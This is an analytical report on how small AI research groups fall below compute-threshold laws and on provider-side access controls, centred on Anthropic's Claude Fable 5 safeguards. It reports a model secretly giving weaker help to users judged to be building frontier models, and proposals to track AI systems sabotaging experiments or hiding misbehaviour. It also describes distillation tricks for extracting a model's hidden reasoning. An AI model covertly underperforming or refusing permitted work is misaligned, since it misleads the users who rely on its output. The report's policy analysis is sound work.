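A group that retrains a large open-weight model is probably also outside both state laws. Both count the original training run and later fine-tuning towards the 10²⁶ operations, but they define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing. The EU's guidelines have a similar effect. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a group that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the group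 can't know or estimate the original compute and the original model posed systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

California's legislature deliberately left small developers out to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also wrote that these companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may be needed then.

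Regulators may not have enough staff to monitor even the companies these laws cover. The EU gained the power to demand access to frontier models on August 2, 2026, but its evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In April, Bertuzzi (2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*) expected tens of models to pass the 10²⁵ threshold within months. If so, the unit could soon have about as many models to evaluate as it has staff.

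### A month of training on 64 chips

How far below these lines is a small group? An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training typically uses perhaps 40% of that. Thirty days is about 2.6 million seconds, so 64 chips would do

64 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 × 10⁶ ≈ 6.6 × 10²² operations

| Legal line | Operations | Multiple of this run | Time needed on 64 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model (indicative) | 10²³ | 1.5 | 45 days |
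| EU, presumed systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 150 | 12 years |
| California and New York, frontier model | 10²⁶ | 1,500 | 124 years |

The group comes close only to the lowest threshold, above which the EU generally treats a model that can generate text, images or video as general-purpose. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a working paper had proposed setting this threshold at 10²² operations, which the group would have passed on its fifth day.

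These lines measure the computing that goes into a model, but people worry about what the model can do. Better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed for a given capability every year. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, a run of this size will match today's 10²⁶-operation models after

years = ln(1,500) / ln(r)

Estimates of r vary widely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a factor of about 3 a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of 6. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these and other estimates and gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks only at the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute, and gets 16 or 60 depending on the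 averaging method.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives the lowest rate in the table below. METR cited this study, by Gundlach and colleagues, on how efficiency gains grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues retrained old and new designs at small sizes. Epoch AI reports that switching from an older design to a modern Transformer made training 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extended to 10²³ operations, close to the size of the group's run, the results imply a rate of 2.23 a year. The largest experiments used only about 10¹⁸ operations, so this is a very long extrapolation.

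The last column shows what happens if AI doubles the speed of software progress, so that each year brings two years' worth of gains:

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Source | Years to close the gap | Years at double speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.23 times | Gundlach and colleagues, at 10²³ operations | 9.1 | 4.6 |
| 3 times | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | 6.7 | 3.3 |
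| 6 times | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| 10 times | Epoch AI | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 16 times | MIRI, median | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 60 times | MIRI, weighted average | 1.8 | 0.9 |

Cheaper chips would shorten these times only slightly. If a dollar buys 30% more computing each year, Epoch AI's 3.2 years becomes 2.9 for a group with a fixed budget.

The higher rates may suit a small group better, because it only has to match a level that someone else has already reached, and distillation can help. But much of the measured progress may have come from methods that work best in very large runs. Gundlach and colleagues think most of the algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023 could have come from two such changes. A group that applies the average rate to a month on 64 chips could therefore gain far less than it expects. Three to seven years seems a reasonable guess at current speed,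 though even that range may be too narrow. The double-speed column also depends on the gains reaching outsiders, and the labs now publish much less about their methods than they used to.

At the end of this period the group's run would still take 6.6 × 10²² operations, no closer to the 10²⁶ line, though the resulting model would be better. To keep covering the same capability at Epoch AI's rate, California would have to divide its threshold by ten every year. After just over three years of this, the law would apply to a $138,000 training run, and so to a great many start-ups and university labs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* likewise concludes that treaty inspectors have to monitor more and more computing, or start by monitoring a lot of it.

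California's Department of Technology will recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify who is covered. A compute threshold is hard to verify for small groups, because nobody outside knows how long 64 chips ran or how efficiently. In Europe, the Commission must also amend its thresholds when necessary to reflect better algorithms and hardware. But the problem Bertuzzi describes there is that the 10²⁵ threshold will soon cover too many models. Raising it would help a team of 36 concentrate on the most capable ones, but would leave an even larger range of models below the threshold.

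### Capabilities spread, but the frontier moves first

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the standard argument that this spread is dangerous and the main reason to worry less. It defines a model's performance as p = f(i), where i is the money spent on training compute and f improves as chips and algorithms get better. Each year, a given level of performance therefore costs less to reach, which the paper calls the access effect, and a fixed budget buys better performance, which it calls the performance effect.

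Falling training costs can greatly widen access to a given level of AI performance. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. If a certain level of performance lets a model design a weapon or break into a power grid, the largest developers will reach that level first, followed by well-funded companies and eventually individuals. By then, a government would have to watch so many people that it would be unlikely to stop all of them.

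The performance effect is the reason to worry less. The improvements that let a small group reach last year's frontier also advance this year's, and the large labs are increasing their budgets too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the most compute-intensive models use about 5 times as much training compute each year. If that continues for the 3.2 years in Epoch AI's row, a lab that trains with 10²⁶ operations today would use about 170 times as many. The gap in training compute between the lab and the group would grow from 1,500-fold to about 250,000-fold.

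A dangerous capability should usually appear first at a company that governments already know about. Pilz and colleagues use the term "critical period" for the time between this discovery and the capability's spread to malicious or irresponsible people. Governments can use this time to strengthen defences, with help from these companies' stronger models, or to restrict other things an attacker needs, such as custom DNA.

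This works only if the lab notices the danger and tells someone who can act on it. Pilz and colleagues warn that labs may miss some dangerous capabilities until after release. A better model also may not help the defenders. Even a very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a slightly weaker one. And once a model is good enough for a particular attack, improving it further may add little, so attackers can catch up even while the labs stay ahead in general.

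The critical period may also be much shorter than the table of training runs suggests, because a small group can download an open-weight model instead of training one from scratch. Barry estimates that these models are 6 to 7 months behind frontier models on cybersecurity. If a lab finds a new hacking skill three months before releasing a model, defenders who are told immediately have about nine months before open-weight models catch up, rather than the six they would have if they learned of it at release.

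Some dangers may not appear first at the frontier. Pilz and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, the protein-structure model, needed only about 10²⁰ operations to train. The 64 chips could do that many in little more than an hour. A specialised model that predicted how viruses interact with human cells could be similarly small and could help someone design a weapon. A compute threshold would never reveal it, and a lab that builds general-purpose models might have no reason to look for the capability. Expertise and biological data may be harder to get than the chips, but a compute threshold doesn't measure either.

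### What the provider can see

Small groups that use hosted models are less hidden than these calculations suggest. Pilz and colleagues note that a developer who offers a model through an API keeps control over how people use it. A coding agent that works on a research project also has to read the project's code, error messages and often results. The provider can therefore receive a more complete account of the group's research than a government gets from a large lab. Before coding agents, most of that information stayed on the group's own computers.

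Anthropic's reports on distillation show that a provider can learn a lot about how its models are used. The company could tell what Zhipu and Xiaomi were each using Claude for. But most of the operations it reported were very large. Five people who spend a few hundred dollars a month look like any other customer, and most AI research looks like ordinary programming, so a provider would need some reason to look more closely.

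Provider logs also have weaknesses as public oversight. Providers often keep them for only 30 days, while a research project may take six months. A group can write its training code with one company's model and analyse the results with another's, so neither company sees the whole project. A provider that notices something worrying may also have no duty to report it. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents involving their own frontier models, which mostly means harm that has already happened, but it doesn't require them to report a customer whose research looks dangerous.

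Letting a company read their prompts can also hurt small groups, because the company may be their competitor or the subject of their research. A non-profit testing whether Claude deceives its users might reasonably not want Anthropic to see the test in advance. Both a group like this and a group that wants to hide something harmful have good reason to run an open-weight model on their own machines.

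The visibility of a group's work therefore depends more on how the group gets access than on how much access it has. A team that moves from working without AI to using a hosted agent becomes more productive and more visible, though only to the agent's provider. If it later moves to its own copy of an open-weight model, it keeps most of the productivity, but the provider no longer sees its work.

### What the labs keep to themselves

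Outsiders can see large labs' buildings and spending but much less of their research, although the case for keeping research in these labs assumes that outsiders can see what happens inside. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that included staff from frontier companies. Researchers at these companies often use new models for their own work before release. The workshop's most worrying scenario was a huge, secret acceleration with few visible effects until the resulting systems start operating outside the company. A small group with 64 chips is far less likely to cause such a surprise.

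The current laws help only a little. California gets its quarterly summaries of internal risks confidentially, and the state's public records law exempts them from disclosure. Toner and colleagues found in January that neither SB 53 nor the EU's code of practice did much to reveal how far AI research had become automated. They also thought that the AI Act might not cover a model used only inside a company and outside the EU. By September, Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, was warning companies not to assume that unreleased models are exempt. The EU's AI Office has at least begun to follow research automation, which it included in a review of technical developments presented to an advisory forum in November, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

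Several researchers therefore want companies to report regular measurements. Chan and colleagues propose 14 of them, and think governments should set up confidential reporting for four in particular:

- how much AI contributes to high-stakes decisions, such as which training runs to start
- how often AI systems try to subvert the research, for example by sabotaging experiments or hiding misbehaviour
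- how the company divides its compute between activities, since a shift towards running models internally may mean that agents are doing more of the research
- what share of research spending goes on compute, which should rise as machines replace staff

No single measurement would settle much, but Chan and colleagues think it would raise significant concerns if AI were making more of the big decisions while reviewers found more defects in its work. Toner and colleagues would also track the gap between a company's best internal model and its best released one, which should be fairly easy to disclose. They warn that strict legal duties could backfire, because companies now share some information with governments informally and might share less if their lawyers had to approve every disclosure.

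These proposals are for large companies, and extending them to small groups would make little sense because a team of three has no useful ratio of staff to compute. Chan and colleagues suggest reporting how much less compute it takes each year to reach a given score, which could still help governments keep track of small groups indirectly. If the labs reported this every year, even as an industry average, regulators would have a better idea of which row in the table of rates to believe and how quickly their thresholds were going out of date.

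### Whether it has already happened

It is hard to tell whether a small group has already reached a dangerous capability without outsiders noticing. The public would find out only if the group published its work, someone leaked it, or an attack led investigators to the group. A lack of public cases would therefore be weak evidence that none exist.

The sources that take the possibility most seriously don't base their case on a real example. The virus model in Pilz and colleagues' paper is hypothetical, and California's legislature describes the risk from smaller developers as a future one. Stan reports an incident just before the EU's new powers began, in which an AI agent hacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face, but it involved OpenAI, one of the most closely watched companies in the world. This fits the view that new dangers appear at the frontier first, though incidents at large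 labs are also the most likely to become public.

A small group that did this would probably retrain an open-weight model or build a small specialised one, and either project could stay well below every threshold in these laws. A group could plausibly do this, which is a good reason to look for cases, but we can't tell from that how likely one is.

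## Limits on help with building frontier models: the case of Claude Fable 5

A provider that sees every request can also choose which ones its best model answers. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it set the model up to give weaker help, without disclosing this to users, to anyone who seemed to be building a frontier model. After two days of protest, it replaced this with a visible fallback to an older model. Few small groups build anything like a frontier model, but many write code that looks like the code used to build one.

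### From a hidden limit to a visible one

Anthropic's launch announcement listed three subjects on which Fable 5 would pass requests to Claude Opus 4.8: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation. Users would see a notice each time. Limits on help with a fourth subject, "frontier LLM development", appeared only in the system card, a 319-page document about the model's safety. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) reproduces the original passage, which gave three examples: pretraining pipelines (the software that prepares data and feeds it into the main training run), the infrastructure that spreads training over many chips, and the design of AI chips.

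Users making these requests would see no notice or change of model. Anthropic would instead alter the prompt, push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction (a steering vector), or add a small set of retrained parameters. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The limit would therefore be rare overall but more common within those organisations. If they sent as many requests as the average organisation, it would have weakened about 30% of their requests or more. If they sent ten times as many, it would have weakened about 3%.

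Researchers found the passage within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Lambert called the hidden limit "appalling". Even Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic a month earlier and praised the model, thought its safeguards overall were a little too "trigger-happy".

By 11 June Anthropic had apologised and promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 (Willison 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether. Fable 5 then went offline until 1 July because of US export controls imposed over a separate matter (Poireault 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*).

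### How the fallback works, and why it raises more false alarms

The visible version relies on a classifier, a separate AI system that checks whether a request belongs to a restricted subject. What happens next depends on how the user reaches the model, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, which the company revised on 11 June:

- In the web, desktop and mobile apps, the newest Opus model answers, and the app tells the user which model it used.
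- In the API, the default is to block the request and return a reason in a standard format. Developers can write their own code to try another model, or ask Anthropic's servers to do it automatically.
- In some other Claude interfaces, the fallback is automatic and users can't change it.

Anthropic said it had chosen the hidden version of the safeguard because people can probe a visible one, so a visible one has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one could be narrower and ready sooner, with very few false alarms. If you think of the classifier as giving each request a score, Anthropic has to choose the cut-off that triggers the fallback. Lowering it widens the safety margin but also catches more harmless requests.

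Lowering a classifier's cut-off can add many false alarms, because real frontier development is so rare. Suppose, in a made-up example, that 200 of every million requests concern it. A narrow classifier catches 180 of them and wrongly flags 0.01% of the rest, or about 100 requests. It flags about 280 requests in all, or 0.028%, which is close to Anthropic's 0.03%, and about a third of those flags are mistakes. A wider classifier catches 190 but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, or about 1,000 requests. It catches ten more real cases, but about 84% of its flags are mistakes.

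Anthropic's explanation is plausible, but it leaves out the harm a hidden mistake can do. As mkotlikov points out in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, users can work around a block they can see. They can't work around a worse answer, or complain about it, if they don't know the answer was made worse. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* credits users' complaints with making Anthropic's earlier classifiers more precise. With no complaints, the hidden limit could also have grown without outsiders noticing. The essay also raises the question of why, if hidden measures are harder to get around, Anthropic didn't use them for cyberattacks, where they would seem to matter more. Anthropic's stated wish to release the model quickly may explain most of this.

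One commenter on the essay was checking doubtful mathematics in a machine-learning preprint when the new safeguard switched the work to Opus 4.8. The commenter thought the work was high quality and wouldn't have noticed the switch without being notified. So the fallback may have made little difference to this user. The commenter's experience also suggests that users would have had trouble noticing the hidden limit.

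### Anthropic's reason

The system card bases the restriction on section 6.1 of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February. In that section, Anthropic worries that its progress helps other developers build equally risky systems sooner, perhaps without matching safeguards. It lists three ways this could happen: others might distil its models, they might learn its methods from leaks or by studying the models, and its commercial success might attract more investment and computing power to the industry.

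None of these involves a customer asking Claude to write training code. Anthropic added that case in June, when the first version of the system card cited recent models' ability to speed up their own development. But in the same card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, was not close to replacing its research scientists, and saw no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI.

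The two positions are compatible, since a rival that becomes 1.5 times as fast could still be a concern. METR's November estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate also makes the June worry look more reasonable than the card's own evidence did. Mowshowitz now seems to find the company's reassurances hard to accept. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the card for a later version, discusses this risk under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2".

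It's less clear that slowing other developers makes the world safer, and the Risk Report calls this uncertain. Faster progress leaves less time to study each generation of models, improve safeguards and pass laws. But it may also preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states. And it may bring very advanced AI while chips are still fairly scarce and developers still use today's methods, which Anthropic thinks are less likely than some alternatives to produce dangerous goals.

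The restriction also can't slow everyone equally. OpenAI and Google have strong models of their own, so losing Fable 5 would have little effect on them. It would mostly affect a few fairly large companies that have enough chips for a very large training run but no comparable model to help with it. Some of these may ignore Anthropic's contractual ban on building competing models. Anthropic said it wanted the classifiers to stop the developers most willing to do so, which is a sensible aim.

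### Where frontier development begins

The most practical objection is that no clear line separates frontier development from other work. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Ready (2026) describes training two models for a small travel app, one to represent text as numbers and one to rank search results. Ready points out that start-ups now routinely train and fine-tune models with techniques that only AI labs used a few years ago.

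mkotlikov explains why a classifier would struggle with this. A pretraining pipeline consists of a program that loads data and a plan for dividing it up, and distributed training means keeping several GPUs in step. The code follows the same patterns for a frontier model and for a small one, with no label that tells the classifier the scale. This is a little overstated, because a coding agent often reads files that do give the number of chips and the size of the model. A request to train 124 million parameters on eight GPUs should be fairly easy to let through. A short question about one function, with no such file attached, is much harder to judge.

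Safety research has the same problem. Some of it changes how a model learns during pretraining, and some examines a model's internal workings, so both can involve a lot of training code. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes asking friends in the field whether their projects would trigger the hidden limit. Almost none could tell, and they were reluctant to use Fable 5 at all. If a safety researcher avoids the best model for a month because of a limit that would never have applied to their work, the research is set back as much as if the limit had applied.

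The visible fallback fixes much of this, though it doesn't settle which requests should be restricted. A researcher can now try a request and see whether it triggers the fallback, so a classifier error wastes some time instead of casting doubt on every result.

### Self-interest, and Howard's alternative

Many critics thought Anthropic was protecting its business. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, told followers that the policy strengthened the case that safety talk had been an excuse for monopolistic behaviour. In *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert argued more specifically that Anthropic was open about its limits on cybersecurity and biology but hid the one that protected its lead, and asked why it didn't use a classifier to downgrade AI research requests as well. Anthropic did so two days later, which removed the inconsistency but not the suspicion about its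 motive. The system card's contents list still calls the first version "competitive use safeguards".

Mowshowitz replied in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic has legitimate reasons not to want others to build frontier models with its product, even if competition is one of them. In this view, the serious mistake was hiding the limit, and the company corrected it within 48 hours. The reply is convincing that a company may refuse this kind of help, since few people would expect a car maker to lend its engineers to a rival. But Anthropic gave safety as its reason, and its right to refuse doesn't show that refusing makes anyone safer.

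Other critics objected to the power this gives one company. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argues that a small number of people at Anthropic decided overnight that a normal use of AI belonged with bioterrorism and cyberattacks, and that this also makes it harder for academics, open-source developers and other labs to catch up. Behnam Neyshabur, who formerly co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, said that concentrating these abilities slows science and is bad for humanity on balance. A reader of the essay suggested that the restricted Fable 5 is disappointing compared with an unrestricted one, but looks better compared with no release at all, which was also an option for Anthropic.

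Jeremy Howard, who heads the non-profit research group Fast AI, thought Anthropic had the policy backwards. In his view, the leading company was using its best model for its own frontier research while weakening it for everyone else who tried to do the same. Goldman quotes him as saying that this means "the AI frontier advances, & power imbalance increases." His criticism implies that the leading lab should be the one to abstain from using the model for frontier research.

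If the aim is to slow the overall pace of AI development, Howard has a strong argument. Anthropic's own researchers use its models more intensively than almost anyone, and they also have unreleased ones. Limiting 0.03% of traffic doesn't reduce that use. If Anthropic abstained from it, the gap between the lab and everyone else would narrow, whereas the classifiers widen it slightly.

But if Anthropic abstained alone, OpenAI and Google could carry on, and the lead might pass to a company that Anthropic trusts less. The Risk Report argues that staying at the frontier allows Anthropic to make safety practices cheap enough for others to copy, and gives it credibility with policymakers. This argument serves Anthropic's interests, though it could still be true. Abstention would also be hard to check, because an outside body would need something like the internal access METR had this autumn to know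 that the lab was not using its best model.

### What a small group loses

Most small groups rarely do the work Anthropic named. They fine-tune existing models, test other companies' models, or run experiments on a few GPUs. The revised system card no longer gives the 0.03% estimate and says only that the classifiers should not affect the vast majority of AI development and research. The groups most likely to be flagged are probably those that pretrain small models from scratch, like the speedrun contestants, and those that write software for training across many chips.

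When the classifier flags a request, the user loses whatever advantage Fable 5 has over Opus 4.8, which seems small for ordinary coding. Developers who switched from one to the other in June got work merged at almost the same rate with both. The hypothetical 30-week project would take 22.5 weeks with an agent, including two weeks of coding. If the classifier flagged every coding request, and Opus 4.8 made coding four times as fast instead of five, the coding would take 2.5 weeks and the whole project 23.

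In the first 24 hours of Prime Intellect's automated optimiser test, Fable 5 cut 280 training steps and Opus 4.8 cut 110, so a group that had to use Opus 4.8 throughout might lose about 60% of the gain. But Prime Intellect is an outside company, and Fable 5 still came first by a wide margin, so unless the company had special access, the classifiers can't have passed much of the work to Opus 4.8. This is indirect evidence that Anthropic's safeguard mostly doesn't affect small training experiments.

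Even a low rate of false alarms can disrupt a long run. Suppose an agent sends 1,000 requests overnight and each has a 0.03% chance of being flagged. The chance of at least one flag is 1 − 0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 26%. The real chance would be lower for someone building a website and higher for someone debugging a training script. By default, the API doesn't answer a flagged request, so an agent that isn't set up to handle this may stop partway through the night. A small group can prevent this by turning on the automatic fallback, if it knows about the setting beforehand.

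People who study the models lose more, because they need to know which model did the work. For example, the limits kept Kirgis and colleagues from testing Fable 5's full abilities. If a fallback happens halfway through such a test, the score reflects a mixture of two models. The hidden version of the limits would have been much worse, because nobody outside Anthropic could have told whether a low score meant that the model was bad at research or that the company had made it bad.

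The safeguard does very little to protect against dangerous small groups. A group that retrains an open-weight model to hack hospitals never sends Anthropic a request about a pretraining pipeline. If it asked Fable 5 for help with the hacking itself, the relevant safeguard would be the cybersecurity classifier.

### Where things stood in December 2026

Anthropic has since released two newer versions, and it is unclear whether the restriction still applies. The summary and introduction of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, from September, mention safeguards in areas "such as biology and cybersecurity" but not frontier model development. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), from November, describes the newer model's safeguards in the same two areas. Fable 5's launch announcement also left out frontier model development, though its system card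 covered the subject in detail, so these omissions don't show that Anthropic has dropped the restriction.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have published a false-alarm figure for the AI development safeguard, even though it warned in June that making this safeguard visible could mean more false alarms. For biology, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported an update in August that cut fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. The cybersecurity classifiers in Fable 5.1 raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, though they are still more likely to trigger than those in Claude Opus 5. Moonshot found that 35% of long software tasks set off a fallback in Fable 5, which shows how often long tasks can trigger one, but the figure doesn't isolate the AI development safeguard.

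Evaluators whom Anthropic invites can get around the problem because the company gives them different versions of a model, including some without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. METR, for example, tested Mythos 5's research abilities before release. Other outsiders have fewer options. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1 to vetted users through verification programmes for the life sciences and, since the autumn, cybersecurity, but its descriptions of these programmes don't mention one for AI research. A university group studying how models behave during training would apparently have to make a private arrangement or accept the classifier's decisions. A programme for AI research would be an obvious remedy, but Anthropic would then have to decide who counts as a safety researcher, which is at least as hard as deciding what counts as frontier development.

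It is also unclear whether OpenAI or Google limits help with frontier model development. OpenAI gave METR an unrestricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the ordinary version had restrictions, but we don't know whether any of them concerned AI research. If a company used a hidden limit, ordinary use wouldn't reveal it, because users would notice only that the model was sometimes worse at certain tasks, as every model is. The public learned about Anthropic's hidden limit because people read a company document that described it.

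## Other access controls and what each would stop

The classifiers on Fable 5 screen one request at a time. Providers and governments can also restrict who may use a model, how much they may use it, how much of its reasoning they see, and whether it is released to the public. Most of these controls already exist in some form. They are usually aimed at Chinese companies or hackers, and they affect small research groups mostly as a side effect.

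### Contracts and identity checks

Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing models, and the other large American labs have similar terms. These bans cover coding, experiments and data generation, but a lab can enforce them only when it detects a violation. A five-person team using an agent to write a training script looks like any other customer. The bans therefore mostly restrain groups that check their contracts, such as start-ups whose investors employ lawyers.

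Terms of service could gain force if governments treated a breach as theft. The proposed Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would require assessments of attempts to extract models' abilities, create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. 何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, reports criticism that the bill relies too heavily on breaches of terms of service, which vary between companies and can change often. Critics would limit it to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and add protection for open-source work and safety research. That version would be much better for small groups, because a university lab that openly fine-tunes a small model on a few thousand of Claude's answers may break the terms but commits no fraud. The bill still wasn't law in mid-November, when Hansen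 (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged Congress to pass it.

Identity and location checks reduce all three uses, but only for people the provider wants to exclude. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. The companies it accused in February got access anyway, often through resellers. Anthropic says these resellers spread their traffic over networks of fraudulent accounts, both on its own API and on cloud companies' platforms. A distiller can also avoid customer checks without opening an account, by buying other people's conversations with a model from third parties. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this harder to stop than direct attacks.

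The most drastic identity control so far came on June 12, when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5, wherever they lived. The order covered the company's own non-citizen staff, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended the model for everyone because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality. In a university lab with many PhD students from abroad, a similar order could bar some students from using the agent while their labmates keep access.

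An ordinary identity check is a much smaller burden for an honest group in a permitted country, which only has to show its documents once. The check doesn't limit what the group can do, but it makes it harder for someone the provider has banned to return under another name.

### Vetted access and withheld models

In April, Anthropic shared Mythos Preview only with selected partners. Researchers who wanted it for ordinary coding had to wait only two months before anyone could pay for Fable 5. The hacking abilities stayed restricted because Anthropic gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

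Vetting can limit one skill to approved users while the public gets the rest of the model, provided that a classifier can recognise the skill. Classifiers can do this fairly well for hacking, but would struggle with AI research. The main drawback is that some people with a good reason to have access aren't approved. When the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 on June 26, it approved a set of US organisations first, and other partners in the United States and abroad were still waiting four days later.

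If a lab delays a model or never releases it, nobody outside the lab can use it for any of the three purposes. Outsiders lose the difference between that model and the next best one they can get. As with the fallback to Opus 4.8, the loss is probably small for coding and larger for automated experiments.

A lab that withholds a model also loses the sales it would have made from it. A commenter on *Model access for third-parties* doubted that AI companies could keep growing without selling better models. Another replied that they could keep their largest model for internal use and sell smaller ones distilled from it. If that happened, small groups would still see prices fall and models improve, and might not realise how far behind the companies they were.

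Government testing can also delay a release. Anthropic has promised US officials expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so they can test the models and their safeguards before release. This testing may be worth a few weeks' delay, but a long queue for it would keep the new model from every outside user while the lab's own staff continued to use it.

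### Prices, limits and hidden reasoning

When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic planned to let subscribers use up to half of their weekly allowance on it for one week, and then charge them by usage. After subscribers complained, Anthropic extended their access through July 12, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

Raising the price of a strong model would mostly limit data generation and have less effect on the other two uses. If the price doubled, a coding subscription would still cost far less than a salary. In METR's speedrun tests, experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so the total cost of those runs would rise by 10% to 30%. But a group that wanted to generate as much data as DeepSeek used for R1's students would pay about $202,000 instead of $102,000, because nearly all its money goes on the teacher's answers. A higher price would also fall hardest on students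 and on groups in poorer countries, while a well-funded group with bad intentions could still pay it.

Labs have more precise ways to stop distillation. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the amount of data distillers harvest by around 90% to 99%. The distillers mainly want the reasoning that Claude writes before it answers. According to 许, in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, Anthropic now does the following:

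- It stops new API accounts from editing Claude's earlier context, a trick that distillers used to draw out protected reasoning. Anthropic applies this to all API accounts on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, including those on cloud platforms.
- It runs classifiers that block attempts to extract the reasoning, for example by asking Claude to translate it into another language. They wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of requests.
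- It charges for most blocked requests and lowers the usage limits of accounts that keep trying.

In an Anthropic test, a student model trained on Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%. Without the student's score before training, we can't tell how much of the benefit is lost when only summaries are available, but a small group would probably be very happy with a model that scores 71.8%.

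Even at the top of the 90% to 99% range, the new defences could let through a lot of data. Anthropic accused Alibaba of collecting over 151 million exchanges in three months. Stopping 99% of them would still have let about 1.5 million through, nearly twice the 800,000 samples that DeepSeek used to train R1's student models. Not every exchange makes a usable sample, so the real margin is smaller.

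Detecting bulk copying is even less useful against small groups. The campaigns that Anthropic reported in February averaged about 670 exchanges per account. At that average, two accounts would be enough to collect the 1,000 examples behind *s1*, and a busy programmer could easily send that many requests in a month. A small distiller is therefore very hard to identify by volume. Hiding the model's reasoning does affect a small group, but the group can switch to an open-weight teacher.

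The US government has mostly encouraged these defences without adding penalties. A White House memorandum in April committed the government to help companies coordinate, develop best practices and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum on adversarial distillation*. The think tank IAPS argued in *AI Distillation Attacks* that the memorandum needed specific accountability mechanisms and a link to policy on advanced chips. In July, Johnson (2026) reported in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* that an official had accused Moonshot of using Fable to build Kimi K3. Yet by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, over distillation (Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight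 Models*). A week later, lawmakers from both parties proposed a bill to develop federal guidance on distillation attacks, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*.

### Limits on weights

The US government could try to block small groups' access to Chinese open-weight models, but so far it has chosen not to. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported in July that the administration was defending open-weight models while making accusations against Moonshot.

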